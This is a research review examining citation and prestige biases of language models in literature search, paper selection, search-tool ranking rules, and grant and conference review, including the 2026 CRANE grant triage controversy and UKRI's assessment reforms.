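Models may give null results lower scores, as they did with reports of failed treatments in clinical medicine. The word "no" was associated with lower scores in five journals, but this is weak evidence because the word appears in all kinds of sentences. Word counts are even less informative about replication studies. "Replication" was much more common in the higher-scoring half, almost certainly because it referred to viral replication.

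It is harder still to tell from this evidence how models would judge datasets and software, because all these experiments used articles or conference papers. A model could judge the article that describes a dataset, but the dataset's value depends on whether its labels are accurate and whether other people can use it. To judge that, the model would need to open the files. Current models can run code, so an assessor could ask one to install a piece of software and try it, which few panels have time to do.

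### Learned taste or sound judgment

A model that had learned only what highly cited papers look like would still pass many tests. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of machine-learning papers, assuming that the weaker paper should attract more critical comments. With GPT-5.5, the best system was right 87% of the time when the stronger paper was among the most cited and the weaker one had been rejected and never published, but 66% of the time when the stronger paper had been picked for an award or a talk and the weaker one was an ordinary rejected paper.

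Both results beat guessing, though the second has a wide margin of error. But the most cited papers probably were better than the unpublished ones, so a model that favored citable papers would give the same answers as one that judged content well. The papers also date from 2021 and 2022, so the model's training data may have included discussion of the successful ones.

Combining the two kinds of edit would separate taste from judgment more clearly. Each paper would appear in four versions, pairing sound or flawed content with plain or attractive writing. If a serious flaw lowers the score by 1 point and attractive writing raises it by 0.1, the model is mostly judging content. If the flaw lowers the score by 0.1 and the writing raises it by 0.3, an attractive flawed paper will score 0.2 higher than a plain sound one.

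Another test would use papers whose quality and citations disagree. Several experts would rate each paper without seeing its citations, and researchers would then fit

model's score = *a* + *b* × expert rating + *c* × citations

A sound judge should have a large *b* and a *c* near zero. But with only one expert per paper, even a perfect judge could have a positive *c*, because the expert makes mistakes and citations would reflect some of the quality the expert missed. Averaging more experts reduces this problem, but only if they don't share a preference for citable work.

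The slowest test, which may be the most convincing, would be to record a model's scores for papers on the day they come out, wait five years, and check whether the scores better predicted which papers people cited or which findings replicated.

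## Which papers models pick in literature search and triage

People who ask a language model for relevant literature tend to get highly cited papers. The model may recall those papers most easily or select them over others, or the developers of a search tool may have chosen to rank them higher. Each cause would need a different remedy, so it helps to separate what models recall from memory, what they choose from a supplied list, and how search tools order their results.

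### References from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many relevant references for each paper as the paper actually had, without using web search.

About 43% of GPT-4o's 274,000 suggested references matched a real publication in the researchers' database. Of these, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among human authors' references. GPT-4o also favoured famous journals. The ten it suggested most included *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation*, but not *PLOS ONE* or *Applied Physics Letters*, which were both among the ten that human authors cited most.

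GPT-4o's suggested references were on topic, with titles about as close in meaning to the paper as those of the paper's actual references. Only 8.8% of the real publications it suggested appeared in the paper's own reference list, so it wasn't reciting memorised lists. But 28.7% overlapped with its suggestions for other papers in the sample, so it was repeatedly suggesting some of the same works.

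The citation gap remained when Algaba and colleagues compared publications from the same year, and when they counted only citations from the first five or ten years after publication, so older papers' extra time to collect citations doesn't explain it. GPT-4o suggested more books than the human authors did, and books tend to be highly cited, but the journal articles it suggested also had unusually high citation counts.

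Some of GPT-4o's suggested references didn't exist, so Algaba and colleagues also compared the real ones with an equal number of the most-cited works in the paper's own list. If 13 of 30 suggestions were real, for example, they were compared with the paper's 13 most-cited references. In most fields, GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. The difference was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine. The sample included only 15 philosophy papers, so that result means little, but medicine was one of the largest fields. GPT-4o's suggestions in medicine were cited about as much as the papers' own most-cited references.

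The main alternative explanation is that a model can recall only what appears often in text. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4o generates references to 50 highly cited papers and 50 ordinary ones. The highly cited titles appear thousands of times in its training text, so it gets 80% of them right. It gets only 5% of the ordinary titles right. The rest are garbled or invented and match nothing in the database, which leaves 40 highly cited papers and 2 or 3 ordinary ones. About 94% of the real references are then highly cited, although only half of the attempted references were. In this example 42.5% of the suggestions exist, almost exactly the share that Algaba and colleagues found.

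The comparison with the most-cited human references weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. It shows that in most fields GPT-4o did more than recall the famous part of the list the authors would have written. But GPT-4o could draw on the whole literature, and the papers people mention most on a topic will usually have more citations than the top of any one reference list. Algaba and colleagues accept that uneven coverage in the training text may cause part of the bias.

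The same group had found a similar bias a year earlier. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to fill in missing citations in machine-learning papers published after its training data ended. It favoured highly cited work more than the human authors had, even after controls for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did the same. The references the models invented resembled the real ones they suggested, so the models seem to have learned what a typical reference looks like, in addition to remembering particular papers. But invented papers have no citations, so they can't show a preference for highly cited work.

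Newer models also tend to pick highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten of these models, including two from the GPT-5 family. The real references they gave had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100.

Two details of this audit fit the memory explanation. First, between 77% and 92% of the real references were free to read, compared with 50 to 55% of the literature as a whole. Free articles are easier to collect as training text, and few people would treat free access as a mark of quality. Second, the two models that invented the most references had the weakest bias towards popular papers. That could happen if they more often generated titles they had only partly memorized, getting some obscure ones right and many wrong.

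Models can remember the papers that end up highly cited without having seen their citation counts. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) measured the correlation between how well models remembered 549 computer science papers and how often those papers were cited. For eight of ten models, the correlation was higher for papers from 2024 than for those from 2023, although the newer papers had hardly any citations when developers trained the models. Presumably people were already discussing the papers that others would later cite.

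Models' lists can be conventional in the kind of research they include as well as in citation counts. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises a study by Tian and colleagues (2024), who found that models mostly recommend incremental research rather than work that disrupts a field. The models' recommendations showed weaker biases by gender, ethnicity and country than real citation patterns.

A list of papers that a model recalls from memory can produce a Matthew effect, because a researcher who copies it cites papers that already have hundreds of citations. This may do little harm to a student who wants the standard works on a topic. The list is weak evidence that the model uses citations as a sign of quality, since the model might have recommended other papers if it could recall them.

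### Choosing from a list without names

When a model is given a list of papers, it doesn't have to recall them from memory. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded famous classics. They kept the titles and abstracts, but invented the authors' surnames, assigned random years, and hid the venues and citation counts.

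Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then each wrote 120 short pieces, half literature reviews and half position papers. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly drawn papers and could cite at most 10. This limit was needed because models in a pilot without it cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones.

Even a model that picked blindly would cite some papers more than others. To find out how much more, Alemohammad and colleagues took the same sets of 30 papers and the same number of citations, and replaced the model's choices with random ones, 150 times over. About 1,200 citations shared among 120 papers come to 10 each on average. By luck alone, the top 12 papers get about 15.6 each, or 15.6% of the total. A share well above that is a sign of preference. These are the results for five of the models:

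| Model | Share of citations going to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

All eleven models fell between 23.3% and 30.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited each of its top 12 papers about 30 times. An average paper came up only 30 times, so Gemini must have cited those 12 nearly every time they came up.

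GPT-5 never cited 19 of the 120 papers, far more than random selection would be expected to leave out. Each paper had a one-in-four chance of being in the list for any piece, and a random selector would cite a listed paper about a third of the time. The chance of a given paper going uncited in all 120 pieces would then be (1 − 0.25 × 0.33)¹²⁰, or about 0.00003.

The models also largely agreed about which papers to cite. After a correction for noise, the correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.71. It was 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies. In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared in a list, all eleven models cited it. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about five times in a million. Dividing the work evenly among the eleven models removed only 28% of the excess concentration.

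This is the best measurement so far of the uniform taste that Wilder worried about in peer review. But it covers only one topic in machine learning, and citing a paper in a short essay is very different from deciding whether to fund its author.

The papers that models favoured were mostly about theory or core methods, and the ones they neglected were mostly about applications. For example, models favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and neglected a paper on 3D object detection. Models may therefore prefer some topics when they choose what to cite, as they do when they score quality.

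### The comparison with experts

Experts spread their citations across the 120 papers almost as evenly as random choice would, which suggests that relevance alone doesn't explain why the models favoured some papers. Eight researchers who knew the field saw the same lists with the same limit and completed 53 of the 120 tasks. On those 53 tasks, random choice would give the top 12 papers 18.7% of the citations, a higher share than over all 120 because chance has more effect when there are fewer tasks. The experts' pooled choices gave their top 12 papers 18.9%, while the models gave theirs between 24.5% and 31.9%.

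Unlike the experts, the models had to write as well as pick papers, so Alemohammad and colleagues had them repeat the tasks without writing anything. The models' picks were just as concentrated. The researchers estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

One expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison is mainly between eleven models and one person. Pooling people with different tastes can hide their preferences, but this expert's choices also looked random when analyzed separately, with 19.6% going to the top 12 papers compared with 19.9% expected by chance.

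An expert who thought some of these papers were clearly better should have picked them repeatedly. Perhaps the expert saw little difference between them, because almost every paper in each list was relevant to the topic, "knowledge distillation or model compression". Or perhaps, after reading hundreds of abstracts, the expert was choosing any ten that would do. In either case, the experts' choices are a doubtful standard of good judgment. Nobody rated the papers' quality, so we can't tell whether a consistent preference is a fault or whether the preferred papers are better.

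The result shows that a reader choosing papers by relevance could make different choices from the models. The models' choices therefore reflect a preference beyond relevance, and there is no evidence yet about whether that preference is good.

### Absorbed consensus or a judgment of content

All 120 papers were public, so the models could have recognised them despite the false names. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had each model rewrite every title and abstract, then had GPT-5 mini repeat the task with each set of rewrites. Four sets changed the wording thoroughly while keeping the meaning, and with these GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed (their correlations with its preferences for the original versions were 0.96 to 1.00).

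They also gave each title and abstract a different invented author and year and moved it to a different place in the lists. GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text. Overall, about 90% of the variation in how often it cited each paper came from the paper's content. About 5% came from the invented names and years, mostly the surnames, although these were random.

These tests rule out memorised wording, but a model might still recognise a paper from its ideas. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed a consensus about which papers people cite, or arrived at similar judgments about what a citable paper reads like. If they absorbed a consensus, blinding doesn't remove the citation norm.

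An experiment on economics papers provides some evidence that models don't simply copy citation counts when they choose what to read. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked which ones it would read in full, with no limit on the number. Across 500 separate runs, it chose 17 articles on average and never chose 24 of the 114.

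How often the model chose an article correlated only weakly with the article's citation count (a rank correlation of 0.288). The correlation would probably have been stronger if the model had learned which articles researchers cite most. But the oldest of these articles had been out for less than two years, so their citation counts were still noisy, and the model's training text may have contained little writing about them.

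### Repeated rounds

Models now write papers as well as choose them. To study how their preferences would work in a literature increasingly written by models, Alemohammad and colleagues added the 120 papers that models wrote in each round to the pool for the next. After eleven additions, the pool had grown from 120 papers to 1,440, and one in twelve was an original human paper. The experiment used eight OpenAI and Google models. Claude models were dropped because they kept exceeding the limit of ten citations.

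At the start, all 30 papers in a list were real and the models had to cite 10, so they cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw one. By the end, only two or three of the 30 were real. The models then cited a real paper 63% of the times they saw one on average, and the model with the strongest preference did so 92% of the time. Real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%, compared with the 8% or so that random choice would have given them.

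This rate can rise even if a model's preference stays the same. Suppose a model cites one of 30 papers and is three times as likely to pick a given real paper as a given model-written one. If all 30 are real, each has a 1 in 30 chance, or 3.3%. If only two are real and the other 28 are model-written, each real paper has a chance of 3 / (3 + 3 + 28), or 8.8%, because fewer of the other papers are the kind the model prefers.

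Comparing lists from the same round confirmed that a paper's chance of being cited depends on the other papers in its list. For the model with the largest effect, each extra real paper in a list lowered another real paper's chance by about 3 percentage points. For two of the eight models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Competition can't explain the whole rise, though. When half the papers in the pool were real, models cited real and model-written papers at almost the same rate. The gap opened later. In the final round, models cited first-generation model-written papers 40% of the times they saw them, and most later ones about 28%. The later papers may have been worse, in which case it was reasonable for models to prefer the real ones.

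The models agreed much less about the model-written papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68). This hints that they had learned an existing consensus about the real papers, because a shared general sense of what makes a paper worth citing should apply to new papers too. But the agreement could also be lower because model-written papers don't vary in the same ways as real ones.

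These rounds don't reproduce the usual Matthew effect. Each new list was random, so being cited didn't make a paper easier to find, and models couldn't see which papers others had cited.

### Visible journals and popularity

In ordinary use, a model often sees the journal's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between papers with equivalent content but different venue labels. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision.

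The models therefore considered whether a venue suited the topic, not just how famous it was. Some general journals, such as *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, did well on every topic. Khan and colleagues also replaced each venue's name with its h5-index, the h-index of the papers it has published in the last five years. The models consistently preferred the higher number. DORA and CoARA tell assessors not to judge a single paper by venue-level citation metrics of this kind.

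A forced choice between equivalent papers doesn't measure how strong a preference is, because even a tiny one could decide every comparison. The twelve models were also fairly small, though the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the source mostly didn't work, but their tests with real-world data used news stories and online sellers, not papers.

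Chupilkin tested how visible popularity affects which articles GPT-5.6 Sol chooses. In one condition, each run could see how many earlier runs in its group had chosen each article. Five groups of 100 runs with these counts chose 73 different articles between them, compared with 90 for five groups without the counts. In an average group, 80% of the choices went to about 13 articles with the counts and 23 without them.

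The model might have liked the popular articles regardless of their popularity, so Chupilkin also assigned popularity at random to 20 articles of middling appeal. In each group of ten runs, half the articles started with a displayed count of five earlier readers and the other half with zero, and every article was tested with both counts. The model chose an article 60% of the time when the article's count started at five and 14% of the time when it started at zero.

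This is a Matthew effect, because the head start was random. The gap between 60% and 14% probably exaggerates the effect of a head start, since articles with a zero beside them may have lost readers. The number also counted earlier readers, not citations, and the experiment used one model and one journal. But most databases display a citation count beside each paper, and a model that responds this strongly to five earlier readers would probably respond to 500 citations too.

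### Ranking rules in search tools

A literature assistant can favour highly cited papers even if its language model has no such preference, because the developer can write that rule into the ranking. Keenious and Elicit, which make such assistants, describe some of their ranking rules in their help pages. The librarian Aaron Tay quotes the company behind a third assistant, Consensus, on how it ranks papers (Tay (2025), in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*).

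| Assistant | What happens by default | Filters the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Keenious | More citations, more citations than is normal for the field and year, and a place on Norway's official list of publication channels all move a paper up | Year, document type, peer-review status |
| Consensus | Citation count, date and journal reputation help reorder the best 1,500 matches | Journal rank, citation count, study design |
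| Elicit | Journals of every rank are eligible | Journal quartile, minimum citations |

Keenious ranks papers by relevance first and says its other signals modestly adjust the order of papers with similar relevance. It gives a larger boost to journals on the higher of Norway's two levels, and says that unlisted journals get no penalty. But a paper that gets no boost still ranks below similar papers that do.

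Elicit lets users decide whether to filter papers by journal, but calling the filter "Journal quality" influences that decision. Elicit's *Filter by journal quality* explains that the slider uses the SCImago Journal Rank, a measure of prestige based on the citations a journal receives. Setting it to the top quartile removes every study in a lower-ranked journal, however good, though a user may think they are removing only weak studies.

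Consensus goes further in its medical mode, which searches only clinical guidelines and the top 1,000 medical journals. It also labels some papers "Highly Cited", although the University of Virginia Library notes in its guide that Consensus says this doesn't make their results more valid. Tay is wary of ranking papers by strength when some of the signals depend on the journal.

Developers chose these ranking rules and wrote them in a few lines of code, which they can quickly change. Norms that a language model has learned are harder to examine because they are spread across billions of internal numbers, and researchers can only infer them from experiments. Changing the rules doesn't affect what the model has learned, nor does retraining the model remove the rules. Developers may have good reasons for the rules, since a search can return thousands of matches and users want some protection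 from junk.

*SPAR* (2025), a research project on academic search, prompts a language model to rank papers higher if they come from top venues or from authors with a high h-index. The designers chose these criteria, but the prompt doesn't list the top venues, so the ranking also depends on which venues the model treats as top.

Ranking by citations may not help people find what they need. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict which papers review articles would cite, starting with papers of similar meaning. Giving weight to citation counts or to newer papers generally made the predictions worse. Among papers on the same subject, review writers apparently had no strong preference for the most-cited ones.

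A tool's results alone can't show how it selects papers. An audit of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, found that three venues supplied 29% of the 262 references it gave in answer to ten questions (*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026)). One of the three was a preprint server, and another was *PLOS ONE*, which accepts papers for soundness, not importance. The 29% share doesn't show that Asta favors prestigious venues, because large venues will supply many references even if a tool ignores prestige.

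When a search tool passes its results to a language model, the preferences of the two stages multiply. Suppose 10% of the papers that match a question are highly cited (odds of 1 to 9). If the search ranking doubles the odds that a highly cited paper reaches the model, these papers make up 18% of those the model receives (2 to 9). If the model then doubles the odds again, they make up 31% of the final list (4 to 9), about three times their original share. Anyone checking such a tool needs to examine the papers the search stage discarded as well as the ones the model chose.

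## Models in grant review and national research assessment

In 2026 a UK research network used AI to reject about half the applications to a funding call before anyone had read them. Most funders give models much less power, or none, but many are testing them. Few of the funders' rules cover the standard a model should apply.

### The CRANE call

CRANE is a cybersecurity research network funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national funder UKRI. It passes some of this money on in small grants. In June 2026 it invited proposals for projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to give, in grants of up to £50,000. The word limit for proposals ranged from 1,500 to 4,000, depending on the size of the grant.

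CRANE (2026) warned in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It said that human reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would decide the final ranking. The call closed on July 31. On September 25, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before a human saw them. Academics protested, and by October 5 CRANE had committed to redoing the review for all applicants, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

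CRANE had published seven criteria: fit with the call, research quality and novelty, the importance of the security problem, deliverability, outputs and legacy, value for money, and responsible research. In slides for applicants, CRANE phrased each as a question, such as whether the plan was realistic for its size and timeline. No criterion mentions journals, citations or the standing of a university. But deliverability covers the team as well as the plan, and every proposal had to describe the researchers' track record.

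Neither document names the model, gives its prompt, or specifies whether it would apply all seven criteria or see the applicants' names, so it is unclear which standard the model applied. If it read the track records, it could have marked people down for the journals they published in, as four models did in the experiment with *Nature* and an obscure journal. Even the prompt would show only what CRANE asked for, so someone would have to rerun the proposals with the names and journals changed to find out what the model did.

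The promise of accountable reviewers also didn't help applicants in the rejected half, because no reviewer had read their proposals. The panel's final ranking covered only the remaining proposals. The panel could balance topics across the awards and settle ties in favour of early-career researchers, but neither power could help applicants the model had already removed.

### Six models on 2,267 UK applications

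Whether it is reasonable to reject half the applications this way depends on how well models rank them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the protests, provides the best evidence. It tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications from 2023. These came from two open calls run by EPSRC and two run by its social science counterpart, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). UKRI required the models to run offline in a secure environment to keep the proposals confidential, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

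The prompts used UKRI's criteria, such as whether the work is timely, important and feasible. The main model scored each application ten times, with two versions of the instructions and five wordings of the request. The researchers compared its average scores with those of expert reviewers and panel members. Reviewers are specialists who each assess individual applications, and panel members later assess many shortlisted applications before the panel meets.

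These are the average rank correlations for the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| Experts | Model and experts' average | Model and one expert | One expert and another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.263 | 0.186 | 0.242 |
| Panel members | 0.165 | 0.144 | 0.381 |

The model agreed with reviewers slightly less than reviewers agreed with each other. It agreed with panel members much less than they agreed with each other, but this comparison is biased against the model because panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, and the model did not. Some of the panel members' agreement probably comes from having read the same reviews.

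Gemma's scores are useful only as a ranking, because they were higher than the reviewers' in all four calls and less spread out. Its averages had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the six-point scale, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers' averages. The two models designed to reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, matched the reviewers less well than Gemma did. None of the six models is close to today's best, so these figures may understate what a funder could now achieve.

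UKRI supplied only the parts of each application that set out the project's vision and approach, so the models could not see a track-record section. The models were still instructed to assess the team's experience, skills and leadership, in case the approach section mentioned them. The approach section might also reveal the applicant's university, since UKRI asks how the applicant's research environment will contribute. Thelwall and colleagues consider their correlations conservative because the human reviewers had the whole application.

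The study therefore can't show whether models favour prestigious applicants. Adding the track records wouldn't settle the question, because closer agreement with reviewers could come from better evidence of competence or from a shared preference for famous universities.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared language models' scores with expert reviewers' scores for 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma 3 27B's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the reviewers' scores when it read titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read full texts. Agreement with these reviewers may not mean good evaluation, however, because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that the reviewers of the same applications had favoured men and people with personal ties to committee members.

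### Triage, extra reviewers and the final panel

When a model's scores correlate with reviewers' scores at 0.26, using it to reject a few applications does much less damage than using it to reject half. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the model's bottom tenth would eliminate about 3.5% of the applications that reviewers placed in their top tenth, and rejecting its bottom half would eliminate about 31%. A lottery would eliminate 10% and 50%, so the model is better than chance in both cases, but a cut as deep as CRANE's would still lose nearly a third of the applications that reviewers liked most. CRANE's model may have been better or worse than Gemma.

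The reviewers' averages are also unreliable, which makes the model look worse than it is. If reviewers' errors are independent, one reviewer's scores should correlate at √0.242, or 0.49, with the average of a very large number of reviewers. The model's scores should correlate with that consensus at 0.186 / 0.49, or 0.38. On this measure, rejecting the bottom half would lose about 24% of the best tenth. The same method gives the value of combining the model with human reviewers, if the funder first stretches its scores to the same spread as theirs:

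| Who scores the application | Expected correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |

Replacing one of three reviewers with the model would reduce accuracy somewhat, but less than leaving the place empty would. This estimate was calculated from averages rather than measured in an experiment, and it counts any bias that all reviewers share as part of the consensus.

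Thelwall and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They think models could help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, replace one reviewer or flag cases where the reviewers may all be wrong. They consider the correlations too weak for a model to replace experts at the final panel. If the reviewers' averages are right, someone who used Gemma's scores to choose the better of two proposals would be correct 57% to 61% of the time. A panel often has to choose between proposals close to the funding line, where the differences are smaller. The panel also considers factors that no single score includes, such as whether a field needs more early-career researchers.

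They allow that a funder might accept an AI decision on its own in exceptional cases, including very small grants that aren't worth the experts' time. CRANE's grants, some of them only £10,000, nearly fit that description. The protests suggest that researchers need more than a good argument about costs to accept the result.

One reason may be that using a model changes who is responsible. UKRI designs its calls and chooses the reviewers, but it largely leaves the outcome to academics who know the field. Thelwall and colleagues argue that if a model replaces some of these academics, part of their responsibility moves to the funder, which then has to watch for biases and side effects.

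### Practice at other funders

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has used AI for triage longer and more cautiously. Carbonell Cortés, López-Verdeguer and colleagues (2024) describe a pilot in which an algorithm looks for immature biomedical proposals and suggests that a human overseer remove them before peer review. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the system's three algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. Two people then checked these and reinstated 46, leaving 76 rejected. Of the 638 applications that went to specialist reviewers, 34 won funding.

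The human check reversed 38% of the system's suggestions. If the reinstated proposals later did as well as the rest, two or three of them won grants. They were probably weaker than average, so the real number may be lower, but without the check none of them could have won. The foundation also flagged only 17% of applications, whereas CRANE rejected about half.

Unlike a chat model given a prompt, the foundation's system learned its standard from successful past applications, so it favors whatever earlier panels rewarded. If those panels preferred applicants from well-known institutes, and the application text contains signs of this, the system can learn the preference even though nobody wrote it down. The two people who check the flagged proposals can correct this only for applicants the system scores too low, because they don't see the weak proposals it let through for resembling past winners.

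Smaller programmes face the same pressure. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* describes a summer research fellowship for undergraduates that received about 3,000 applications for 2026. The review system's developers used models because human graders take time to recruit and calibrate, and still score inconsistently. The system uses a structured rubric, so the programme's staff at least have to state what they want before scoring begins. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how Stanford Impact Labs, a US funder, is learning to use AI in its grant decisions, and reports that some competitions draw more than 100 proposals for every award.

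### UKRI's reforms

Funders have good reasons to look for help. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and those to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships by 142% (*Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). If funding stayed the same, a 57% rise would cut a 20% success rate to below 13%. Reviewers are also hard to find. Sandström and Thelwall were told that reviewers decline nine out of ten UKRI requests, so getting three reviews takes about 30 invitations.

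UKRI wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031. Salmon (2026) reports in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told members of parliament the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target. *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* lists eight measures that UKRI will bring together from October 2026. They include limits on applications to popular calls, larger and longer awards, interviews for riskier awards, and distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI will also test weighted criteria.

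Only one of the eight measures uses AI in assessment, and it doesn't affect any live application. UKRI and its Metascience Unit will run models on past applications and compare the results with human decisions. The unit is also developing separate indicators of quality. For new applications, UKRI is testing an initial triage in which its own staff make the rejections. So CRANE, a network that UKRI funds, had gone further than UKRI was ready to go.

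The Metascience Unit has been preparing for wider use of models in grant review. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, from KMi, a research institute at the Open University, describes a project with about £200,000 from the unit. The project set out to test models as triage tools, as third reviewers, as "meta-reviewers" that combine other people's opinions, and as specialists that each score one criterion, such as originality. The study of 2,267 applications is part of this work. RoRI's *AI in Funding* mentions a wider set of UKRI projects on AI desk rejection, reviewing and meta-reviewing.

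The retrospective trial could mislead UKRI if agreement with past decisions counts as success, since a model can have the same biases as past panels. The same archive would be well suited to an audit experiment. UKRI could change the university or the publication list in old applications, run the model again and see whether its funding recommendations change. This would put nobody's grant at risk, and it would use real applications, whereas the audits of papers and candidates have mostly not used real material.

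*Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), the Innovation and Research Caucus' advice to UKRI, recommends AI for administrative stages, such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. CRANE could still have been defended under this recommendation as pre-screening. Checking whether an application is complete is an administrative task, but deciding that it is among the worse half requires a judgment about the research. That judgment is also the final decision for the applicant.

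### Conferences and national assessment

The largest known use of models in review is at AI conferences. AAAI added an AI review to 22,977 papers submitted to its 2026 conference. It had announced that these reviews would supplement the human ones and would give no ratings or recommendations, so they could affect decisions only by influencing people. Because AAAI also hides authors' names from reviewers, a preference for famous laboratories would have had little effect, although a preference for certain topics or styles could still have shaped the comments.

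At ICLR in the same year, models had more influence and less supervision. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI. According to a post by Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), 21% of the conference's 76,000 reviews were written entirely by AI, and more than half contained some AI text. For the roughly 16,000 reviews written entirely by AI, which included scores, each reviewer chose the model and the prompt. Organisers can check what one official model was told to look for, but checking thousands of private prompts is practically impossible.

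The same could happen to national assessments. Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman divide them into three groups by how exposed they are to AI. Systems that pay universities according to papers indexed in databases or published in listed journals are the most exposed, because AI makes plausible papers easy to produce. For example, one public health database in the United States was the basis for about 4 submitted papers a year until 2021 and for 190 in the first ten months of 2024.

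The REF and its Italian equivalent, the VQR, are at "significant risk". Assessors may use models in secret, and bans are hard to enforce. If model scores match panel scores reasonably well, governments may also question paying for panels. The safest systems in this classification are advisory ones like the Dutch Strategy Evaluation Protocol, in which a panel talks to the department face to face and the result doesn't directly affect funding.

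These scenarios are plausible but have not been measured, and they concern fake papers and hidden AI use more than prestige. The order looks different if the worry is that models bring back old standards. A system that pays by journal list already builds prestige into its formula, so a model can't add much. The REF is at greater risk because it tells assessors to ignore journal impact factors, and an assessor who privately consults a model could bring in a preference that the rules exclude.

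Models could also affect the REF before any panel meets, because universities choose which papers to submit. A 2025 report by Richard Watermeyer and colleagues found that some universities were already using generative AI to prepare for the next REF, due in 2029, and that many academics were reluctant to let AI evaluate them. In the test by Langfeldt and colleagues, models scored articles that Sheffield's Information School had already rated internally. A department might use a model in the same way to help choose its submissions.

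A university that uses a model to choose which papers to submit wants to predict the panel's grade, which is slightly different from judging how good a paper is. If the university thinks panels favour certain journals without saying so, it has a reason to let its model favour them too. The panel would then never see some of the papers that might have tested that preference.

### What the rules cover

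Most rules on AI in assessment are about confidentiality and responsibility.

| Rule | Position on AI in assessment | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI policy | Assessors may use generative AI only to polish the language of a review | Confidentiality, integrity |
| European Commission guidelines, October 2026 | Not binding; users should consider whether AI is the right tool for a task | Accountability, confidentiality, disclosure |
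| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 2023 notice | Reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques | Confidentiality, integrity |
| CRANE call document | CRANE may use AI in initial assessment | Accountability, confidentiality |

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* prohibits assessors from entering any part of an application into a generative AI tool or asking one to understand, summarise or evaluate it. They also may not speculate about whether the applicant used AI. The policy lists bias among the technology's risks, but its only specific instruction about bias is that applicants should consider it when they use a model's output. It doesn't mention journal prestige, citations or institutional reputation.

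This policy covers UKRI's own funding opportunities, and it is unclear whether it bound a network running its own call. CRANE had promised to follow confidentiality and process norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice". UKRI's rules would have barred an EPSRC reviewer from asking a chatbot which half of the applications to reject.

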